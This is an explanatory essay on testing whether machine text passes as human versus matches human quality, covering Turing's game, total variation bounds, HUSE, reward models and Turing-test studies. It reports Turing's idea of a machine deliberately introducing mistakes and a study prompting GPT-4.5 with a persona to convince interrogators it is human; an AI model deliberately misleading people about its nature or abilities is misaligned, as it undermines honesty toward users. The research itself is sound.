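# Passing as human and matching human quality: how to test the two claims and which one threatens preference data

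## Two questions a rater can be asked about a text

People who build and study language models often need to know how the text these models generate compares with human writing, and they usually find out by asking human readers, or raters. This work leads to two claims, that readers cannot tell machine text from human text and that machine text is as good as human text. A rater has to answer a different question for each claim, though people often treat the two as one.

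Imagine a short note about rice pudding:

> My gran's rice pudding, and honestly nothing beats it on a cold night. It feeds four and takes 120 g of rice, so if ten of you are coming you'll want 250 g.

One rater reads it and has to say who wrote it. The gran, the cold night and the chatty grammar all suggest a person, so she answers "a person". Another rater gets the same note together with a rival:

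> This rice pudding recipe serves four and requires 120 g of rice. To serve ten people, use 300 g.

He has to say which is better for somebody cooking for ten. Ten people need two and a half times the rice, or 300 g, so he picks the stiff note over the chatty one. If a language model wrote both notes, the chatty one convinced the rater who was judging whether a person wrote it, but lost with the rater who was checking the quantities. The verdicts don't conflict, because the raters were answering different questions.

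In an authorship test, raters say whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but the answer options vary between studies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, used five options from very likely human to very likely machine, with "I don't know" in the middle. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) used four, with no middle option.

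In a quality comparison, raters score texts or choose the better of two, and are not asked who wrote them. Quality must be defined before raters can score it. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, lists fluency, correctness, completeness and appropriateness among the things a rater might judge, commonly on a five-point scale. Some studies narrow it to one property. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) compared Microsoft's translation system with professional translators. Bilingual raters saw a source text and a translation and were asked, "How accurately does the above candidate text convey the semantics of the source text?" They answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

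A researcher can ask about authorship and something else in the same session, provided the answers go on separate scales. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) did this with news articles. Participants rated on one scale whether a human or a machine had written the article, and on another whether it was legitimate or fake. They could therefore rate an article as both machine-written and legitimate, which a single scale from "human" to "machine" could not record.

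### Turing's game and how it became a measure of quality

The authorship test goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question whether machines can think with a more precise one. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, reads their typed answers and must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a simpler version in which the interrogator faces a person and a machine and has to identify the person.

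Turing's game measures the rate of wrong identifications, which he compared with the rate in a game played only by humans. Similarly, machine text passes as human in a given authorship test if raters judge it to be human-written at least as often as they judge real human text to be.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this was a prediction about machines at the end of the century, and the percentage and the time limit are adjustable settings of the test. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that although Turing set no pass mark, later interpreters have often used one of roughly two-thirds to 70 per cent.

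Nobody in the imitation game scores the answers for quality. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Later in the paper, Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine because it would be too accurate at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes". Those mistakes help the machine pass as human, although they would lower its score in a quality comparison.

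Research on text generation kept the question about authorship but mostly dropped the interrogation. In a typical authorship test, a rater reads a finished passage and cannot ask questions. The purpose of the test also changed. OpenAI's researchers used it to gauge the quality of GPT-3's news articles, measuring how well people could tell them from real ones. They argued that training pushes a language model to match the distribution of human text, that is, to produce each kind of sentence about as often as people do. If readers cannot tell the two apart, the match must be close, so they called human inability to distinguish them "a potentially important measure of quality".

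Other writers took the same step without arguing for it. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey of methods, describes human evaluation as a "surrogate of the Turing test" and in the same passage lists overall quality, fluency and correctness among the things such evaluation measures. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey of chatbot research, found more than 27 criteria in use and sorted them by similarity of definition into seven groups, placing "Humanness" in the same group as "Overall Quality".

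The substitution was reasonable while machine text was poor. Repetition and non sequiturs revealed the author and also made the text worse, so a rater who noticed them learned something about both authorship and quality. But the argument from training only ever implied that model text would resemble human writing, and human writers make arithmetic mistakes. A model that perfectly matched a set of human recipes would make the same kinds of mistakes as the cooks, and just as often. Clark and colleagues found that raters judging authorship attend mostly to form, and they advised researchers to move towards evaluating whether a text is useful.

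### Three statements behind "as good as human"

The claim that machine text is "as good as human" can mean any of three things, and a study that supports one may have no data on the others.

It may mean that raters cannot identify the author, a claim that has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, raters call machine text human at least as often as they call human text human. Suppose they call 60 per cent of human articles human, and 80 per cent of machine articles. The machine articles pass, but the raters are reacting to some difference between the two kinds. If the test holds equal numbers of each, reversing every rater's answer would identify the author correctly 60 per cent of the time. In the strong form, machine text is indistinguishable from human text, meaning that no judge of a stated kind can sort the two better than chance, even after being told which label is which.

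Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, gave the strong form a formula. A fair coin decides whether the judge sees a human text or a machine text. Call the coin's result *z*, the prompt *x* and the text *y*. A judge *f* looks at *x* and *y* and guesses *z*. Then

L* = 2 · inf_f P[f(x, y) ≠ z]

where "inf" picks out the lowest error rate that any judge could reach. L* is 0 if the best judge always sorts correctly and 1 if even the best judge does no better than the coin. The gambler above errs 40 per cent of the time, so L* in that example is at most 0.8.

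No one can compute L* directly, because no one has the best possible judge. A human judge is the obvious substitute, and Hashimoto and colleagues note that a human judge's error rate is often treated as the gold standard. They object that people know roughly what other people write but not what a model is unable to write. If a model has learned one good sentence and returns it every time, a human judge who sees one sample at a time will keep accepting it as human, while a judge with access to the model's probabilities would detect the repetition. A claim that model text is "indistinguishable" from human text therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of judge.

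The phrase may instead mean quality parity, which is when machine and human text are equal on average in a quality comparison, within a margin the testers fixed in advance. Hassan and colleagues gave two definitions of parity for translation. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, it reaches parity if its scores across a whole test set show no statistically significant difference from the scores of human translations. They chose the second, which is looser than quality parity because it sets no margin. They added that such parity does not mean the translations are free of errors, and that it does not automatically extend to other subjects or languages. They also described the machine's quality as statistically "indistinguishable" from the human benchmark. The word there describes two sets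 of scores and involves no guess about who the translator was, but a reader who sees it in a headline could easily take it for the result of an authorship test.

Or the phrase may mean that raters cannot rank two particular texts. A pair is rankable if raters pick the same text as better more reliably than chance. Average scores are little help in judging this. If a person and a machine each answer the same hundred prompts, and raters clearly prefer the person's answer on fifty and the machine's on the other fifty, by similar margins, the average scores tie even though every pair is rankable. Rankability also depends on the raters. The two pudding notes are rankable for raters who do the multiplication. Raters who skim might split evenly, or might agree on the chatty note because they like the gran.

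### Preference data and the reward model

Developers use pairs of this kind to train language models. Most models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different answers. A developer shows a rater the prompt and two of these answers, and asks which answer is better. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one item of preference data, and developers collect large numbers of these items.

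Because training can involve scoring far more text than people could read, developers often use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters influence the finished system through the reward model, which can reflect only what their recorded choices contain.

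A choice between two texts is not yet a number, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each text a score *u* and sets the probability that a rater prefers text A to text B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.88 if A's score is higher by 2. If A's score is higher by only 0.2, the probability is 0.55, so about 45 raters in a hundred would choose B.

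Training applies the formula in reverse. It starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Each record adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, a rater who chose A adds a penalty of about 0.13, while one who chose B adds about 2.1, which pulls the two scores closer together. The score *u* therefore reflects whatever influenced the raters' choices, such as correct amounts of rice if they checked the amounts, or tone if they judged by tone.

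The rater who produces these records is asked to pick the better answer, not to judge who wrote it. Both answers in a pair usually come from language models, often the same one, so asking whether a person or a model wrote each one would not help the rater choose. Some developers also include answers written by people, but their raters get the same instruction.

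## What each claim implies about the other

If even the best possible judge can only guess whether a recipe came from a machine or a human, the two sources are equally good on average. But if a real judge can only guess, the sources may still differ in quality. Equal quality does not imply that the texts are indistinguishable, because two sources can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality.

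### How far the best judge can get

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) treats human and machine writing as random draws from all possible texts. The human source produces a text *y* with probability H(*y*), and the machine source with probability M(*y*). As before, a fair coin picks the source and a judge guesses which it was. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities would always name the source more likely to produce that text. She would be wrong when the text came from the other source, so each text adds half the smaller of its two probabilities to her error rate.

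Suppose only three recipes exist:

| Recipe | Human probability | Machine probability | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to 0.7, so the best possible judge is wrong 35 per cent of the time and right 65 per cent of the time.

The usual measure of the gap between two such lotteries is the total variation distance, or TV, which is half the summed absolute difference:

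TV = ½ Σ |H(y) − M(y)|

Here it is ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their difference, and each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, so the smaller probabilities always add up to 1 − TV. The best judge's error is half of that, which gives

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

The quantity L*, which Hashimoto and colleagues defined as twice the lowest possible error, is therefore 1 − TV. (A footnote in their paper defines TV without the factor of one half, which would give 0.6 for the three recipes. Their appendix includes the half, and the relation to L* needs it.)

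Now give every recipe a quality score *q* between 0 and 1. The difference between the two sources' average quality is

Σ q(y) · [H(y) − M(y)]

The bracket is positive for recipes that people write more often than the machine does, and negative for recipes that the machine writes more often. The positive brackets add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. Average quality on a 0–1 scale can therefore differ by at most TV, which happens if every recipe with a positive bracket scores 1 and every recipe with a negative bracket scores 0. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points wide, so a TV of 0.05 allows a difference of up to 0.2 points.

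TV sets no minimum on the quality gap, though. If recipe A scores 1 and recipe C scores 0, the human source is better by 0.3, the most that TV allows. If A and C are equally good, the average scores are equal, but the best judge still identifies the source correctly 65 per cent of the time.

Many quality comparisons report a win rate, the share of pairs in which one source's text beats the other's, counting ties as half. Researchers who build detectors of machine text know this number as AUROC, the chance that a detector's score ranks a random machine text above a random human one. A quality score can serve as a detector like any other, so the limit on detectors also limits win rates:

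win rate ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, gives this bound, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that some pairs of sources reach it. For the three recipes, the upper bound is 75.5 per cent. If recipe A is the best, B is second and C is the worst, the human source wins 69.5 per cent of random pairs.

Conversely, the bound implies that two sources are distinguishable if one clearly wins a quality comparison, even if nobody asked the raters about authorship. If one source wins 70 per cent of random pairs, the total variation distance (TV) between the two must be at least 0.225, and the best judge can identify the author at least 61 per cent of the time.

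### What a failed identification proves

Real judges do not know the probabilities, so their accuracy can only fall short of the best judge's or equal it. Rearranging the formula for the best accuracy gives

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time proves that TV is at least 0.4, but one who is right half the time proves only that it is at least 0, which is true of any two sources.

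A chance result proves little, which is clearest when judges of different skill read the same documents. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 language models who had written the prose of 860 documents. They weighted the results so that human and machine prose counted equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's result shows only that TV is at least 0.1, while Fable's raises the minimum to 0.88.

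On a larger collection from the same 24 datasets, Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human texts. That puts TV at about 0.97 or more for those sources. The figure does not carry over to all writing, because TV depends on which two sources are compared. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth draft write differently, and a model's output changes with its version, prompt and settings.

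Human judges also vary in how well they detect machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. It also cites work in which people who write with language models every day identified machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. The texts differed, so the two results cannot safely be compared directly, but one group's score of 50 per cent does not show how another group would score.

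This is partly because judges pick up on different things. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), trained raters had a median accuracy of 74 per cent, lower than the best automatic detector's. People noticed errors of meaning more easily, while the detectors relied on statistical oddities in word choice. The models in the study are long out of date, but the finding explains how a text can get past one kind of judge and not another.

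An authorship test can prove that two sources are distinguishable, but it can never prove that the total variation distance (TV) between them is small. It therefore can't establish quality parity by showing that the TV is below the parity margin, which would be sufficient. An equivalence test, which can show that a result lies close to chance, can support a claim about the judges who took part, but that claim extends only to judges like them.

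### The implication that does hold

A weaker assumption is enough to guarantee a tie, and it concerns only what the raters notice. Let φ(*y*) stand for everything a rater notices about a text: its tone, its length, the mistakes she catches. Suppose φ has the same distribution in both sources, so that for each prompt any combination of noticed features turns up equally often in human and in machine text. The rater bases her quality score on φ, perhaps with some randomness from mood or fatigue. The proof then takes three steps:

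1. Because the scores depend only on φ and on randomness unrelated to the source, human and machine scores have the same distribution.
2. Draw one human text and one machine text for the same prompt. Swapping the labels "human" and "machine" changes none of the probabilities, so the machine text is as likely to score higher as the human text is.
3. Those two chances and the chance of a tie add up to 1. Counting a tie as half a win gives each source a win rate of exactly 50 per cent.

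The average scores are equal too. The proof does not need TV to be 0, because the sources may differ in ways the rater doesn't notice. The tie holds for her scores, but a rater who notices more may give the two sources different average scores.

That makes it risky to assume that a result from an authorship test will hold in a quality comparison. The same person may notice different things in the two tasks, such as the quantities in the rice pudding notes. The layout can also matter. A rater who sees the two notes side by side finds 250 g in one and 300 g in the other, and the difference may prompt her to check, although neither figure looks odd on its own.

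Raters can also notice a difference and attach the wrong label to it. Imagine that every machine recipe has numbered steps and no human recipe does. Half the raters take numbered steps as a sign of a machine, and the other half as a sign of a professional cook. Overall accuracy is 50 per cent, even though every rater saw and used the difference. If they all find numbered steps easier to follow, the machine wins every quality comparison.

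If most judges make the same mistake, accuracy falls below chance. One such mistake is to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) explains that a habit of answering "human" cannot cause this reversal, because it shifts the threshold equally for every text. He found the reversal in language models that rated German chat messages, some written by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence ratings of one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, put the human message closer to "AI" in roughly 66 to 80 per cent of pairs, depending on the wording of the prompt. Reversing its ratings would have made it a fairly good detector. People who judged the same messages in a separate experiment ordered them correctly, so the texts themselves did not cause the reversal.

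Giving judges correctly labelled examples should fix mislabelling, so the definition of "indistinguishable" includes that step. But the examples have to come from the right kind of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it got the labels backwards on the chat messages.

### Three invented recipe sources

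**A rare fatal error.** Suppose a machine reproduces human recipes perfectly, except that one in twenty lists salt instead of sugar, a mistake no person makes. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine recipes is then 0.05. The best judge says "machine" when she sees the mistake and "human" otherwise, so she is right about every human recipe and 5 per cent of the machine ones. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy is 52.5 per cent.

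To find out how many judgements it takes to tell 52.5 per cent from guessing, a tester can use the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the American standards institute:

N ≥ [ (z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, and p₁ is 0.525. The usual two-sided 5 per cent risk of a false alarm gives a z₁ of 1.96, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as the power of the test, gives a z₂ of 0.84. The test therefore needs about 3,100 independent judgements. With 200, the tester would detect the difference only about 11 per cent of the time, even with the best possible judge.

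Checking the recipes directly is far quicker. A careful rater who reads 59 of the machine's recipes has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with salt. If a ruined pudding scores 0 and the others score 1, average quality differs by 0.05, the most that this total variation distance allows. Whether that counts as parity depends on the margin. A tester might accept one ruined pudding in twenty but not one wrong drug dose in twenty.

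The best judge also does better when she sees several texts from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if TV is above zero for a single text, it approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows. A batch of fifty machine recipes has a 92 per cent chance of containing the salt error, so the best judge of whole batches would be right 96 per cent of the time. Anyone who claims that texts are indistinguishable should therefore specify how many the judge sees at once.

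**Equal recipes in different layouts.** Suppose both sources write equally good recipes, but the machine always numbers the steps and people always write paragraphs. TV is 1, so the texts are perfectly distinguishable, and a judge who knows about the numbering is never wrong. If the layout doesn't affect the raters' scores, both sources have the same distribution of scores, so they are at parity, with a win rate of 50 per cent.

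Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 per cent of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is strong evidence that the developers' texts differ, but it doesn't show whose are better. Some of the clues to a text's developer may well affect its quality, since the models associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. A reader has to look at each clue to find out whether it does.

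**The same mixture of good and bad.** Finally, suppose people and the machine draw from the same stock of recipes, half of them good and half bad. TV is 0, the averages are equal, and no judge can do better than chance at telling who wrote a recipe. If we pair a random human recipe with a random machine recipe, both are good a quarter of the time and both are bad a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, one is good and the other is bad, and competent raters will all pick the good one.

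Half of all random pairs are therefore clearly rankable, even though the sources are identical. Raters can also rank two answers that one model generates for the same prompt, whenever the model's answers vary in quality. So neither indistinguishability nor parity implies that raters can no longer rank texts.

### HUSE, a judge assembled from two numbers

In 2019 Hashimoto and colleagues tried to get near the best possible judge in practice. They called their measure HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. It rests on a convenient fact about the best judge. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a text came from the human source is

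H(y) / (H(y) + M(y))

Those two probabilities therefore contain everything the best judge needs. She can forget the text itself and still make the best possible guess.

The researchers could read M(*y*) directly from the model, and they divided its logarithm by the sentence's length. They could not compute H(*y*), so they had twenty paid online workers rate how typical each sentence was for its context, from 0 (invalid) to 5 (very typical). For sentences from Reddit, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with how often the sentence occurred there, which made it a plausible stand-in for H(*y*).

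For each task, 100 human sentences and 100 machine sentences were plotted by average human rating and model probability. A simple program then classified each sentence as human or machine based on its 16 nearest neighbors. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so like L* it runs from 0 (always right) to 1 (no better than chance). HUSE-Q is the same calculation using only the human ratings, and HUSE-D, the diversity score, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

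| Task and setting | HUSE-Q (ratings only) | HUSE (ratings and model probability) | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline summaries, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Headline summaries, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Story endings copied from the training set | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Casual dialogue, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
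| Casual dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Single news sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

(The paper prints 1.02 as the last diversity score, but its own formula gives 0.98.)

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and a lower value makes likely words more common. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 seemed to make the headlines much better, since HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92 and the program could identify the source from ratings alone only 54 per cent of the time. When the program also had the model probabilities, it was right 87 per cent of the time and HUSE was 0.26. The lower temperature had made individual headlines look more human but made the collection as a whole less like human writing.

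For example, after the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, sacked their president and general manager, a human editor wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The machine's headline said that the Bills had sacked him "as president GM and general manager". Raters gave both an average of 4.3, despite the machine's repetition. In an earlier draft of their paper, Hashimoto and colleagues report that the model assigned a log-probability of −0.9 to its own headline and −5.1 to the editor's. The model hardly ever produced wording like the editor's, but a rater looking at single headlines couldn't know that.

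HUSE is one-sided, like any other judge. A low score proves that the sources differ, but a high score may mean only that the two numbers it uses don't capture the difference. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such a score cannot establish that a model is good.

They nevertheless argued that the best judge's error is the right overall target for a text generator. Human ratings alone miss a lack of variety. Researchers who measured diversity separately often used a different setting than they did for quality, so a system could appear to have both when it had only one at a time. A single error rate penalises both nonsense and monotony. The human text can also come from a group of experts instead of ordinary writers, which weakens the objection that a model would score well by copying common mistakes.

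*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) also treats text as better when a trained detector finds it harder to identify as machine-written. Its measure of closeness to human text correlated at 0.86 with raters' judgements of how human-like the text was, at 0.76 with how sensible they found it and at 0.71 with how interesting. This is fairly good evidence that, among the models of the time, those whose text was closer to human writing also tended to write better, though many of them still made obvious mistakes.

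One objection to the proposal is that the best judge's error does not measure how much a difference matters. Numbered steps that bother nobody give an L* of 0, the worst possible score, while salt in one pudding out of twenty gives 0.95. A model that improved on its human reference would also score worse. If raters gave every human sentence a 4 and every machine sentence a 5, the program could sort them perfectly and HUSE-Q would be 0. This makes the name "quality" misleading, and the rating question adds to the problem. Raters were told to consider grammar, relevance and factual accuracy, but they rated how typical a headline was, so an excellent but unusual one could score low.

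Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some tasks need only quality, not diversity. For example, a cook who wants one reliable pudding recipe loses nothing if the model gives everyone the same one. Asking people to judge how humanlike a text is doesn't solve the problem. Clark and colleagues observed that such ratings leave the criteria to the rater, and they found that their raters underestimated what the models could write. Discriminator error suits a developer who wants a model to reproduce the full range of human writing, but a direct measure of quality is better for someone who needs to know whether the answers are good.

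### The four combinations

A specified kind of judge either can or cannot tell which source is which, and the sources either are or are not at parity in quality, which gives four combinations. The combination in which the judge cannot tell but the quality differs is impossible if the judge notices everything the quality raters notice and knows which label is which. It is possible with a less observant judge, and studies that ask raters both questions can show how often it occurs.

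| | At quality parity | Not at quality parity |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge can sort the sources** | Equally good recipes in different layouts | Recipes from one source contain frequent mistakes that the judge recognises |
| **The judge cannot sort the sources** | Both sources have the same mixture of good and bad recipes | Recipes from one source contain mistakes that the judge misses and the quality raters catch |

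## Running an authorship test and reading its result

Anyone running an authorship test has to decide who will judge, whether the judges see one text or two, how much they read, whether they practise first, how to prompt the model, and which human texts to compare with the model's. Any of these decisions can change the result, so two careful studies of the same model can disagree.

### Six choices that change the result

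The result of an authorship test can depend on who judges. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the same experiment on two groups of people. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they believed was the person. The machine won if the interrogator picked it. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 65 per cent of its games among people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, but only 45 per cent among undergraduates in San Diego. The undergraduates were talking to fellow students, so they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang.

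A judge who sees one text at a time can call them all human. Showing her a human text and a machine text together, and telling her there is one of each, prevents this and lets her compare them directly. Rahimov and colleagues tested the same models in two set-ups. In the simple one, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes for a flat fee. In the harder one, they passed a short quiz on the rules, chatted with a person and a model at once for five minutes, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. An off-the-shelf model passed the first test and failed the second. Because the chat length, quiz and payment changed along with the format, the experiment can't show how much the pairing contributed. Also, every partner in the simple version was a model, so we don't know how often those participants would have called a real person human.

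More text gives an ideal judge more evidence, but it doesn't always help people. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games, in which people exchanged nearly three times as many messages. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a change small enough to be chance, and interrogators still could not reliably identify the person.

Judges who never learn whether their guesses were right can keep a false idea of machine writing throughout the test. The interrogators in these games got no feedback between rounds, so their verdicts can show that a model passes as human, but not that it is indistinguishable from a person.

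A test result applies to a model and its prompt together. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games when the prompt gave it some background and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. It won 73 per cent when the prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73 per cent is the best result of that search.

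**The human texts.** Clumsy human writing can push the result either way. A judge who expects machines to make mistakes will attribute it to a machine, while one who knows that models rarely misspell words will take the mistakes as a sign of a person. The tester should match the human and machine texts on topic and length, or judges can sort them by subject. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had models write articles to match the titles, subtitles and lengths of real magazine and newspaper articles. Recent human texts may contain passages that a model wrote, but older ones may be in a model's training data, and the model may partly copy them. Clark and colleagues used recent local news to limit copying.

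### Accuracy, response bias and sensitivity

Suppose a rater reads 100 human recipes and 100 machine recipes and calls 80 per cent of each "human". She is right about 80 human recipes and 20 machine ones, so her accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as chance. Favouring one answer regardless of the text is called response bias. It doesn't lower her accuracy because she can't tell the recipes apart, but it can hide the ability of a rater who can.

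To separate the two, a tester needs two rates. Call the share of machine texts that a rater labels "machine" H, and the share of human texts that she labels "machine" F. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. The formula assumes that each text strikes the rater as more or less machine-like, that these impressions follow a bell curve for each source, and that she answers "machine" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′. A more cautious rater moves her threshold, which lowers H and F together and leaves d′ alone. For the rater who calls 80 per cent of everything human, H and F are both 0.2, so d′ is 0.

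Now take a rater who labels 8 per cent of the machine recipes and 2 per cent of the human recipes "machine". She is right about 8 of the first hundred and 98 of the second, an accuracy of 53 per cent. Her d′ is −1.41 + 2.05, or about 0.65. If Φ is the reverse of *z*, turning a position on the curve back into a share, then the accuracy open to her is

one text at a time, with no bias: Φ(d′/2) = 63 per cent

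two texts side by side: Φ(d′/√2) = 68 per cent

The second figure is higher because she can compare two impressions and pick the stronger one. The same ability can therefore produce an accuracy of 53, 63 or 68 per cent, depending on the rater's habits and the layout of the test. If a report gives only accuracy for single texts, readers cannot tell a rater with no ability from one who says "human" out of caution. With H and F, they can calculate both the rater's ability and her tendency to say "human".

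A negative d′ means that judges have the labels the wrong way round.

### Showing that judges are at chance

An ordinary significance test can show that judges' accuracy differs from 50 per cent, but a non-significant result doesn't show that they performed at chance, though researchers often write that it does. In the Prolific group, GPT-4.5 without its persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent. That is not significantly below half, and Jones and Bergen call this win rate indistinguishable from a human's. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 32 to 53 per cent, so the results are also compatible with interrogators who pick the real person two times out of three.

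An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming a tie. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a range that counts as chance for practical purposes, say 45 to 55 per cent. She may claim equivalence only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval falls inside it. (That interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end, which keeps the risk of a false claim at or below 5 per cent.)

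The number of judgements follows from the width of the interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy. If judges really are guessing, the observed accuracy will land within 1.28 standard errors of 50 per cent in 80 studies out of 100. For those studies to succeed, 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors have to fit into five percentage points. The standard error of N guesses is 50/√N points, so

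N = [(1.645 + 1.28) × 50 / 5]² ≈ 860

A range of 48 to 52 per cent would take about 5,350. If the judges are slightly better than chance, with a true accuracy of 51 per cent, even the wider range needs just over 1,000.

These figures hold only if the judgements are independent. If a rater's answers tend to be right or wrong together, the tester needs more of them, and 860 judgements of the same ten texts give little evidence about other texts. Response bias can also make a rater seem unable to tell the texts apart when she can. The rater who scored 53 per cent falls inside the range even though she could reach 63 per cent by moving her threshold, so it is safer to run an equivalence test on pairs or on d′.

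### Untrained raters in 2021

The best-known finding that readers did no better than chance comes from Clark and colleagues. They recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person judged five passages of a little over 100 words for $1.25, giving 3,900 judgements in total. The passages were stories, local news or recipes. Half the raters saw human text mixed with text from GPT-2, and half saw human text mixed with text from its successor, GPT-3.

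Raters in the GPT-2 group were right 57.9 per cent of the time, and those in the GPT-3 group 49.9 per cent. The GPT-3 null result is stronger than most in this field because the group made 1,950 judgements, enough for an equivalence test. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 90 per cent interval runs from 48.0 to 51.8 per cent, well inside the 45-to-55 range.

Bias doesn't explain the GPT-3 result either. About two thirds of the guesses in the GPT-3 group were "human", but the published rates imply that raters labelled roughly 35 per cent of the passages from each source "machine", which puts d′ at about 0, compared with about 0.6 for GPT-2's stories. The GPT-3 raters also barely agreed with one another about which passages came from a machine. If they had shared a mistaken idea about machine writing, they would have agreed more.

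The researchers then sorted 150 of the raters' explanations by topic. Form, such as spelling and tone, accounted for 47 per cent of the labels and content for 25 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent concerned beliefs about what machines can do. One rater decided that a person must have written GPT-3's story about a pirate, because a machine wouldn't understand wanting to be home with a wife and son. Raters also cited the same feature, such as formality or a spelling mistake, both as evidence of a human author and as evidence of a machine.

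To see whether brief training would help, Clark and colleagues recruited another 1,170 people and gave them one of three kinds of preparation. The accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

| Preparation | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Written advice on what to look for | 50 | 56 | 50 | 52 |
| Three practice passages with answers | 57 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
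| Three human–machine pairs with answers | 56 | 52 | 51 | 53 |

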